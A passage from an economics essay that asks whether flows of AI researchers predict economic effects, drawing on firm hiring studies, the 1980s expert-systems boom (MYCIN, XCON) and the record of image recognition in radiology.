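A firm might still hire AI staff because its managers expect it to grow for some other reason. Babina and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. Before 2010, when few companies cared about AI, some firms already had ties to universities that were strong in AI research. When those universities later produced more AI graduates, these firms could hire them more easily. The hiring that came from these old ties also predicted growth. This supports the view that hiring AI staff causes growth, provided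 the ties did not help the firms in some other way.

These firms, most of which were already large, grew by developing more products and hiring more staff. Their revenue and employment rose two to three years after they hired AI workers, but Babina and colleagues found no change through 2018 in sales per worker or in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined.

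Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, report that AI staffing now goes with faster productivity growth, though it did not over the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that between 2018 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in a firm's AI share went with 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity, or a little over one point a year. The gains came from AI jobs that build up a firm's own know-how and systems, which takes time. Companies began to take a wide interest in AI in 2012, so the productivity effect at these firms took between 6 and 12 years to appear. The association survives several checks, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the study of university ties.

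Which researchers a firm hires may matter as much as how many. In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers into US jobs. In preliminary results, firms that hired these trainees became 8 to 13% more productive, and the effect grew over time. They also found that the trainees had spread across many industries rather than concentrating in the largest technology companies.

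This seems to conflict with the move toward large, long-established firms that Akcigit and colleagues describe, but an old firm with 1,000 employees may be a bank or an equipment maker. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of this research, Babina (2026) warns that AI datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things.

Firms with AI skills rose in market value before their productivity rose. In November 2015 Google unexpectedly gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, which made deep learning much easier to learn. In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) used LinkedIn records to compare firms that already employed people with AI skills with firms that did not. After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value at firms that were ready to use them.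 The estimate is sensitive to method, and another version gives $3.3 million for firms in the middle and upper-middle range of AI skills. Rock found no matching change in productivity between 2014 and 2017.

The release surprised the market, so it probably caused the rise. But a share price is a forecast, so the rise is evidence that investors expected an economic effect, not that one had happened. In Rock's explanation, which differs slightly from the usual talent argument, investors expected AI skills to become common and cheap, which made the data and systems used with those skills more valuable to the firms that already had them.

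### Job advertisements as an early test

Job advertisements can show that employers want a technology before they have done much with it. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses them to compare 21 technologies, including 3D printing and quantum computing. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used in many industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in those industries. Most ways of identifying one rely on patent citations and need about ten years of hindsight.

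Goldfarb and colleagues used 202 million US job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. For each technology, they measured the number and fraction of its advertisements that were for research jobs, and how evenly all its advertisements, and the research ones alone, were spread across industries. They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. With 20 industries, the coefficient would be 0 if each placed an equal share of the advertisements and 0.95 if one placed them all.

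Machine learning and a group of related data skills ranked at or near the top on these measures. The job advertisements ended three years before ChatGPT's release, so in this case the test produced the right result early. The measures also helped predict how a technology's patents would develop five years later, beyond what its earlier patents already showed. But Goldfarb and colleagues did not test whether the measures predict sales or productivity, and the method ranks technologies without setting a threshold for success. It shows only the order in time between job advertisements and patents.

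Like AI, blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, had attracted developers, money and claims that it was a general-purpose technology, yet it fell outside the leading group. Someone who counted only the people entering each field might have seen a signal in both. The two differed in how many kinds of employers wanted the skill and whether they wanted it for research. A low rank can also mean that a technology is young, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge for quantum computing, so the test is better at supporting a candidate than at ruling one out.

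### Talent may follow money

Researchers may follow funding and fashion. If so, investors can conclude from an inflow of talent only that others have already invested.

Pay data give this objection considerable support. In 2001 the best-paid AI researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the best-paid in universities, and by 2021 they earned about five times as much. These figures exclude gains on shares and options that the researchers still held, so the true gap is probably larger. Rock notes reports from 2018 of top scientists earning more than $1 million a year. Khosla agreed to invest in OpenAI that same year, so pay could already explain why able people were joining AI companies, even if they had no private insight. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, which are so large that accepting one is almost no evidence of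 what the researcher believes.

There is less direct evidence that investment comes first. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examined a LinkedIn-based index of AI hiring in European countries. In one version of the analysis, a country with more venture capital one year had more AI hiring the next. The link was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in two other versions.

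In the index's latest release, the typical country's figure was negative from 2021 through 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. AI hiring picked up about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. An investor who relied on this index in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, would have seen a discouraging signal.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with AI. The index is the growth of AI hiring minus the growth of all hiring:

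$$R = \Delta \log A - \Delta \log B$$

Here $A$ is the number of AI hires and $B$ the number of all hires. If AI hiring stays flat while total hiring falls by 10%, the index rises by about 10 points. The provider does not publish the two counts, so outsiders cannot tell which one changed. Bertamini and colleagues also compared two releases of the index covering the same countries and years. In at least 81 of 208 cases, the two releases' figures had opposite signs, though both releases show the 2024 upturn.

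The study of university ties is the best answer to the objection. It isolates hiring that depended on where firms had recruited before 2010, not on which firms were attracting money at the time, and growth still followed. This suggests that AI staff help a firm grow and are not only a sign that it is rich or fashionable. But this study, like the one by Agrawal and colleagues, compares firms rather than whole fields. A test on whole fields would also have to show that talent flow predicts something that investment data do not, since investment data are easier to get.

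### Early entrants and the later crowd

One defense of using talent flows as an early sign is that the first people to enter a field are more informative than those who follow. This is sound in principle, and a small calculation shows how much it could matter.

Suppose one field in four goes on to have a large economic effect. When pay is ordinary, a well-informed researcher has a 60% chance of entering a field that will succeed and a 20% chance of entering one that will not. Seeing that researcher enter a field should raise its estimated chance of success from 25% to 50%. Now suppose pay rises so much that half of the researchers who would have stayed out of a field join it. The chances of entering become 80% and 60%, and seeing a researcher enter raises the estimated chance of success only to 31%. Seeing more researchers enter does not make up for this, because they are all responding to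 the same salaries.

The two groups are much harder to tell apart at the time. The obvious method is to look for people who moved before pay rose, or who accepted less money to move, but good pay data arrive late. The figures from Akcigit and colleagues appeared in March 2026 and stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the offers of 2025.

Researchers can also be decades early. Hinton co-wrote a paper on training neural networks in 1986, and the people who followed that lead were right about the method, but AlexNet came 26 years later and ChatGPT 36 years later. An investor who had taken their interest as a signal would have judged it a false alarm after ten years.

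Choosing the most able people has a similar problem. Baviskar and colleagues picked their elite scientists by citations, but many citations come only after a field has succeeded. An investor in 2010 could have ranked scientists by their citations at the time, but that list might have differed and included more people from fields that later stalled.

A fairer version of the signal would track a group chosen in advance. Each year, researchers could record which field every new PhD from the same 50 departments enters, what it pays and which offers they turned down. The graduate figures from Miserocchi and colleagues come close, but they record the type of employer, not the offers that people refused. With existing data, people mostly apply the label "early entrant" after they know the outcome.

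### Moves that leave the field unchanged

A researcher's move from one AI company to another is a weaker sign of AI's economic effects than a move into AI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, went from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, helped found OpenAI in 2015, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that investors valued in the billions before it had a product. We may learn something about the employers from each move, but none of the moves added a researcher to the field, because Sutskever was already in it.

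Moves between firms can still help someone choose among companies, and Agrawal and colleagues used them this way when they ranked employers by net departures. But a company that hires a researcher usually takes them from another company, so a year of heavy poaching can leave the total number of researchers at companies unchanged. Large investments in new laboratories have the same weakness as high pay. They are good evidence of what investors believe, but the researchers who join may be following the investors.

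Moves between countries also need careful interpretation. A researcher who leaves Beijing for California adds one to the American count and subtracts one from the Chinese count. Akcigit and colleagues found that the US-born share of AI researchers in American industry fell by 5.5 percentage points between the 2000s and the 2010s, while the shares born in China and India rose by 3.8 and 2.0 points. The number of US-born researchers still grew by about 4,300 because the total number of AI researchers in industry was growing. These figures record birthplace but not arrival date, so they cannot show whether the United States gained researchers from abroad in any particular year. They also end before the competition for researchers in 2025 and 2026.

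By this standard, even the move from universities to companies is not a flow into AI, because Akcigit and colleagues tracked only AI researchers, and a professor who joins Google stays in the same field. Two of the other counts come closer to measuring entry. The number of AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues could match to jobs in American industry rose from about 7,500 in the 2000s to 18,000 in the 2010s. In data from Babina and Fedyk's team, the share of jobs that were AI jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018. Khosla's method requires separating the most able newcomers from the rest, which neither count does.

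## Expert systems in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, people and money poured into AI, soon after one program had matched specialist doctors in a careful test. The attraction was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules to the facts of a case. Programmers wrote the rules by hand, mostly from interviews with human experts. The industry built around these programs began to collapse in 1987.

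### One rule and one patient

The best-known research system was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) describes about 500 rules and a separate inference program that chose which to apply. Under Rule 36, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. The scale runs from −1, certainly false, to 1, certainly true.

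Suppose a patient's blood culture has grown an unidentified organism. The inference program works backward from its goal. To recommend a drug it needs the organism's identity, so it collects every rule that bears on identity, including rule 36. To apply rule 36 it needs the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement, and it asks the doctor for whatever it cannot deduce from other rules. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain that the organism is anaerobic, the program takes the weakest of the three and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

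$$\min(1,\ 1,\ 0.8) \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

Other rules may strengthen that conclusion or support a different organism. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) prints in full a rule that proposes clindamycin or chloramphenicol, each with a strength of 0.99, if *Bacteroides* remains likely. Another rule excludes clindamycin if the patient has meningitis. A doctor could type "WHY" at any question to see the rule that had prompted it.

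### The test against Stanford's specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician who did not know how the program worked chose from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patient actually received was included as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

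| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%, so MYCIN reached human parity against both the average specialist and the best one. Its lead over the best was only two ratings out of 80, and the ratings were not independent because the same eight judges rated all ten patients. The judges also rejected nearly half of what the specialists prescribed, which shows how little experts agreed on the right treatment. The results suggest that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists on written cases of one disease.

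The group ran three evaluations of MYCIN, each with a different design, so an observer could see its level of performance but not its rate of progress. The closest thing to a progress curve in this period is the number of rules in a system, which measures how much work people had put into it.

### Why no hospital used it

MYCIN's builders had stopped active work on it by the end of 1978, before the results appeared in print. They had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their book on the project, explains why. Phoning a colleague was easier than consulting MYCIN. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, which could take half an hour or more when the shared computer was busy. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The doctor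 also could not enter an important fact until the program reached the relevant question.

Liability was another obstacle. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, says that doctors who prescribe without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so they could not simply accept the program's answer. MYCIN could display its rules, but these were often hard to follow out of context.

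The rules also went out of date. Within five years a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and somebody would have had to rewrite the rules. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, and it was hard to raise money to improve a program that already performed well. The builders had documented that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors were satisfied with their own choices, and the builders concluded that "acceptability is different from high performance".

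Their next program, ONCOCIN, supports that explanation. In May 1981, doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it for advice on chemotherapy, whereas MYCIN never entered clinical use. Entering the data took five to seven minutes and replaced a form they already filled in by hand. ONCOCIN's task was easier in one respect, because the treatment plans it followed already existed in writing. Its use also remained limited.

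### What XCON saved

The commercial success of the period was an expert system that checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers chose from a huge range of components, and some of their orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Staff checked each order by hand, and several attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the expert system, known first as R1 and then as XCON. According to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, it arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules.

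Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 Digital's XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy. Both it and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Digital had a reason to advertise the result, because it also sold computers for AI work, but nothing suggests that the savings were imaginary. They equaled about a third of 1% of the company's 1986 revenue of roughly $7.6 billion.

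XCON avoided most of the problems that had stopped MYCIN. Digital owned the whole process and already knew it was a bottleneck, and a mistake meant a faulty order, which is much less serious than an untreated infection. Maintenance was the one problem the two systems shared. XCON had grown to 2,500 rules by the mid-1980s, and the engineers who took it over needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. Digital then set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for this work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. A company with a smaller bottleneck might spend more on the rules than it saved.

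### The inflow of people and money

Polit dates the wave of publicity to about 1982, after XCON's success. Japan's government had made AI the focus of its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build a new kind of computer, and American corporations were taking an interest. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

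The best continuous record of people entering the field comes from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which researchers founded in 1979. Its published minutes show membership rising from 3,000 to 6,100 in the year to August 1984, and from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first three months of 1985 (AAAI, 1985). The tutorials at the 1984 conference drew about 2,600 people and brought in $537,000, more than the rest of the conference combined. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005), who was AAAI's treasurer from 1986 to 1992, credits the expert-systems boom for the crowds and the income.

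People entered the field in large numbers only after MYCIN had matched specialists and XCON was in use, much as researchers moved into companies after AlexNet's win in 2012. Many of them were not researchers. Clancey and Mazzetti (1988) reported in *AAAI News* that 14% of attendees at that year's conference were research scientists, 8% were professors, deans or teachers, and 13% were managers.

Some of the researchers started companies. In *Business Reviews of Initial Companies*, a group interview that the Computer History Museum recorded in 2018, Brian McCune describes one of them, Advanced Decision Systems. Its five founders had noticed that AI was "hot" and put in $10,000 each in 1979. The company depended on contracts from DARPA, other government agencies and a few large firms. By the late 1980s single contracts were worth $5 million to $10 million, and annual revenue peaked at a little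 over $20 million. Most of this revenue paid for prototypes. In 1986 the company reviewed 25 of them to see which could become products, but its first choice proved too slow to sell. Defense money came first and paid the salaries, so the company is also an example of talent following money.

### Forecasts and collapse

In 1984 two prominent AI researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, warned business that enthusiasm for AI was out of control. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, they predicted a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would make severe cuts and serious research would end. The article dates the start of the collapse to 1987, when AI was a billion-dollar industry. They were right to expect a downturn, but serious research survived.

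Optimists were still confident after that. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reviewed *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a book by Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found two expert-system companies, and two co-authors. The reviewer had little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked. That could be true even while the market as a whole shrank, and the claim gives no number to check. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) was more careful. It conceded that the programs were generally narrower and less flexible than human experts, and advised asking how well a given program did on a specific set of tasks.

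Companies that made specialized computers for Lisp, the language of most expert systems, suffered first. Cheaper general-purpose workstations, including those from Khosla's old company Sun, could soon do the same work. Customers did not want Lisp software either, because they had nobody to maintain it.

The number of people in the field was no help in seeing this coming. The 1988 conference still drew 5,588 paying attendees and 96 vendors, and AAAI had about 13,000 members in late 1990, half as many again as in early 1985. Only in March 1993 did the minutes that AAAI (1993) published report that membership had been falling for two years. An investor who waited for that signal would have sold about six years late. (A membership cost between $25 and $40 a year, so people could easily keep it after their work had changed.)

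Money from companies fell much further. Between 1987 and 1992, AAAI's surplus from tutorials dropped from $594,000 to $87,000, and its exhibit surplus dropped from $380,000 to $11,000. McCune and his partners sold Advanced Decision Systems for around $10 million in 1991, and he thinks they could have sold it for $20 million two years earlier.

### False alarm, small market or early signal

The signals arguably pointed to a real but small market. XCON's savings were real, and the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*, text from a 1985–86 exhibit, counts several hundred expert systems in industrial use, on tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. The core of the technology survives in what Software Memories' *AI memories* calls a "rules engine", software that applies a company's written rules to each case.

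If 500 expert systems had each saved as much as XCON, the total would have been $12.5 billion a year, or about 0.3% of US output in 1985. But XCON was the famous success, and the average system probably saved less. If the average was about $1 million, which is a guess, the total was about 0.01% of output, too little to show up in national statistics.

Some of the value of expert systems also appeared in products that were not called expert systems. In 1981 Advanced Decision Systems combined a general version of MYCIN's inference program with a news-search system to find documents for the government. The company rewrote the combined system in a faster language and spun it off in 1988 as Verity, which went public as an internet search company in 1995, 16 years after the MYCIN test. Of the three companies that Advanced Decision Systems spun off, only Verity did very well.

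The argument that the signals were correct but decades early rests on medicine, where later AI systems have again matched doctors on written cases. But those systems learned from data, whereas the newcomers of the 1980s were mostly writing rules, so the work that drew them in was not an early stage of what eventually succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network won the 2012 contest, did belong to the same community, joining AAAI's council in 1988 and becoming one of its first 74 fellows in 1990. But a membership count gives him the same weight as someone selling tools for writing rules. Even if the signal was genuine, a lead time of 40 years is no use to an investor.

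The boom is best counted as a false alarm. Japan's ten-year program and DARPA's $1 billion were meant to produce far more than a few hundred useful expert systems. Ten years after the MYCIN test, hospitals still chose antibiotics without it, and the industry was shrinking. This judgment depends on the size of the predicted effect. A forecast only that a few large manufacturers would save tens of millions of dollars by checking their orders automatically would have been right within seven years.

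## Image recognition and the work of radiologists

Unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, image recognition has a record of benchmark scores that an observer can extrapolate. The record began in 2010, when researchers started the annual ImageNet contest. Each team trained its program on the same 1.2 million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and then tested it on 100,000 new ones. The program could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if the official label was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

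| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

From 2012 to 2015, the error rate on ImageNet fell by about 40% a year. Extending the trend from the 2012 and 2013 results would have put it at 5.1%, the usual human baseline, in 2016. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result below that baseline, an error of 4.94%, in February 2015. The early results were therefore a good guide to the next few years of progress, although nobody had published the human baseline until 2014.

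### One annotator's 5.1%

The 5.1% error rate comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task too hard for untrained people, who often did not know that a category existed, so they relied on two annotators who had practiced. One practiced on 500 photographs, then labeled 1,500 more at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The other practiced on 100, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. At least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs that both labeled.

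The winning program therefore matched the less practiced annotator in 2013, the better one in 2015, and the two combined in 2017. The samples are small. With 1,500 photographs, the standard error of the better annotator's 5.1% error rate is about 0.6 percentage points, so the famous 4.94% result was not statistically different from it. ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better, but more than a third of that annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as telling apart more than 120 breeds of dog.

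Some of the answers still counted as errors may be correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40% of ImageNet's photographs, people picked another label at least as often as the official one. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean machines were better than people at vision in general.

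More researchers entered the field as scores improved. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the three previous contests combined, and the 2014 contest drew 36. Google hired AlexNet's three creators in 2013. One of them, Hinton, stayed for more than a decade, according to The New Republic. Google's winning team in 2014 included two people who had entered the year before for Berkeley and New York University. By 2014 an investor could have seen both the improving scores and the movement of researchers without inside knowledge.

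### What Hinton forecast

In 2016 Hinton applied the trend to medicine at a Toronto conference on machine learning and business. He said people should stop training radiologists because within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

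Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast concerns capability and came due in 2021, or in 2026 at the latest. The advice makes sense only if hospitals will also need fewer radiologists, which is an impact forecast, and Hinton offered no argument for that step. (Khosla's 2012 essays on doctors left much the same gap.)

The advice also had to hold for far longer than ten years. The doctor who wrote The New Republic's article was in college when Hinton spoke and in the second year of hospital training in 2024. Students who started on that path in 2016 would begin their careers at about the end of the longer period Hinton gave, with perhaps thirty years of work ahead of them.

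### The chest X-ray test

A year later, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average radiologist, apparently ahead of schedule. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs and trained it further on about 99,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

For the test, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labeled 420 other X-rays from the same collection. Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent record of which patients really had pneumonia, so they scored each reader on agreement with the others. They compared the program with each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist with the other three and the program. The score was

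$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that the comparison reader also made, and $R$ is the share of the comparison reader's calls that the reader also made. If the reader flags 50 X-rays, the comparison reader flags 40, and both flag 20 of the same ones, then $P$ is 0.4, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.44.

The program scored 0.435, the radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best of them scored 0.442. These scores reflect a great deal of disagreement among all the readers. The program's lead over the average was 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes a tie. The radiologists worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, both of which they would normally use.

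The training labels were poor. Software had produced them by searching the text of old radiology reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked samples of 50 against the images. The pneumonia labels were right in 50 to 60% of cases, depending on how strictly they were judged. Of the X-rays correctly labeled as showing a collapsed lung, 80% already showed a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, so a program could do well by detecting the drain.

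The comparison with the four radiologists did not use these labels, but Rajpurkar and colleagues did use them to report record scores on all 14 conditions in the collection. Their highest score was for emphysema, a lung disease for which Oakden-Rayner found that at most 14% of the labels fit the image. Most of those X-rays showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin.

### Radiology in 2026

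AI products for radiology have multiplied. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices, about 1,230 of them (76%) for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that the agency authorized fewer than two AI devices a year up to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025.

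Authorization lets a company sell a device, but the evidence behind it is often limited. Most devices need only match a product already on the market. Researchers examined 1,357 devices and found that three had been through a study of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

About half of US radiologists use AI. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites an estimate of 48% for 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* still puts the share at roughly half. These figures do not distinguish radiologists who use one tool on a few scans from those who use AI all day, and they do not show what share of practices have bought it. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

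Meanwhile the occupation has grown. Mousa reports that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In *This job has become the ultimate case study*, Eadicicco (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that US radiology employment will rise by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

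Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, up 48% in ten years. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

In November 2026, Jones (2026) described radiologists as still in demand in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. The shortage of 600 people in the article's headline refers to technologists, who operate the scanners.

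This evidence rules out anything like the collapse in demand for radiologists that would have justified closing the training programs. AI may still have saved some labor, since the shortage might have been worse without it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from mammography, where an earlier technology, computer-aided detection, had disappointed. Early trials went well, the FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001. By 2010 the software was checking about 74% of US mammograms alongside a doctor. That adoption rate would have looked like success, but a large study of community clinics found that those using the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers, according to Mousa. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

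The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

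Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
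|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in cancers diagnosed after a clear screening could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI did not make this number much worse, and it succeeded. The rise in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant, which makes the trial much stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

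The saving in work is harder to reproduce elsewhere. If every mammogram gets either one reading or two, a 44% cut means about 12% still got two, and this method could save at most half of the readings. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to remove.

The MASAI breast-screening trial measured a saving in radiologists' time six or seven years after AI matched human accuracy on ImageNet. That is a reasonable lead time for an effect within one screening program. Many Swedish regions have since started using the method, but breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden, so the time saved may go into clearing a backlog.

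### Why high scores did not shrink the profession

Programs often do worse on images from hospitals that were not in their training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai in New York. It ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without 93% of the time for new patients from the same two hospitals and 82% of the time for patients in Indiana.

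Part of the reason is that the network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of NIH's, so ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's would have scored 86%, but that ranking doesn't help in Indiana. The size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and versions trained at a single hospital lost little there. But Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points for other tools, so a careful hospital has to test each tool on its own patients before relying on it.

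Most tools also look for only one condition in one type of scan. According to Mousa, about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US scans. Coverage is widening. One company announced in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) that its products now cover more than 40 findings. The FDA has given another company's software for drafting radiology reports a status meant to speed up review, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

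Law and insurance favor a human reader even where the software is good. The FDA asks much more of a tool that works alone than of one that assists a doctor, and many malpractice policies cover only scans that a doctor has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. David Lubarsky, another hospital chief who spoke on the same panel, later complained that people had misrepresented his own position. He had claimed only that AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients with essentially normal scans. (His clarification appears in Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, and Rad AI sells software to radiologists.)

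If Katz is right, a rule change could affect jobs quickly. The FDA suggested in August 2026 that it might assess generative AI devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A human reader is not always a safeguard. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast specialists with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have been reassured when no prompt appeared.

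Even perfect reading software would leave much of the job. Radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. And if AI makes scans faster or cheaper, doctors may order more of them. Suppose AI saves a fraction $s$ of reading time and the other work grows in step with the number of scans. The hospital needs as many radiologists as before if scans increase by

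$$g = \frac{1}{1 - 0.36s} - 1$$

Radiologists could handle 22% more scans in the same working time if AI halved reading time, and 56% more if AI did all the reading. Increases of this size have happened before. Early in this century, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General were handling 27% more plain X-rays and 98% more CT scans per unit of work. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Across the United States, scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, though better scanners also contributed.

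The 36% figure may be out of date. As a reader objected in a comment on Mousa's article, many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If radiologists spend 90% of their time reading and that work were fully automated, it would take ten times as many scans to keep the same number of them employed, which is hard to imagine.

### Wrong or early

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

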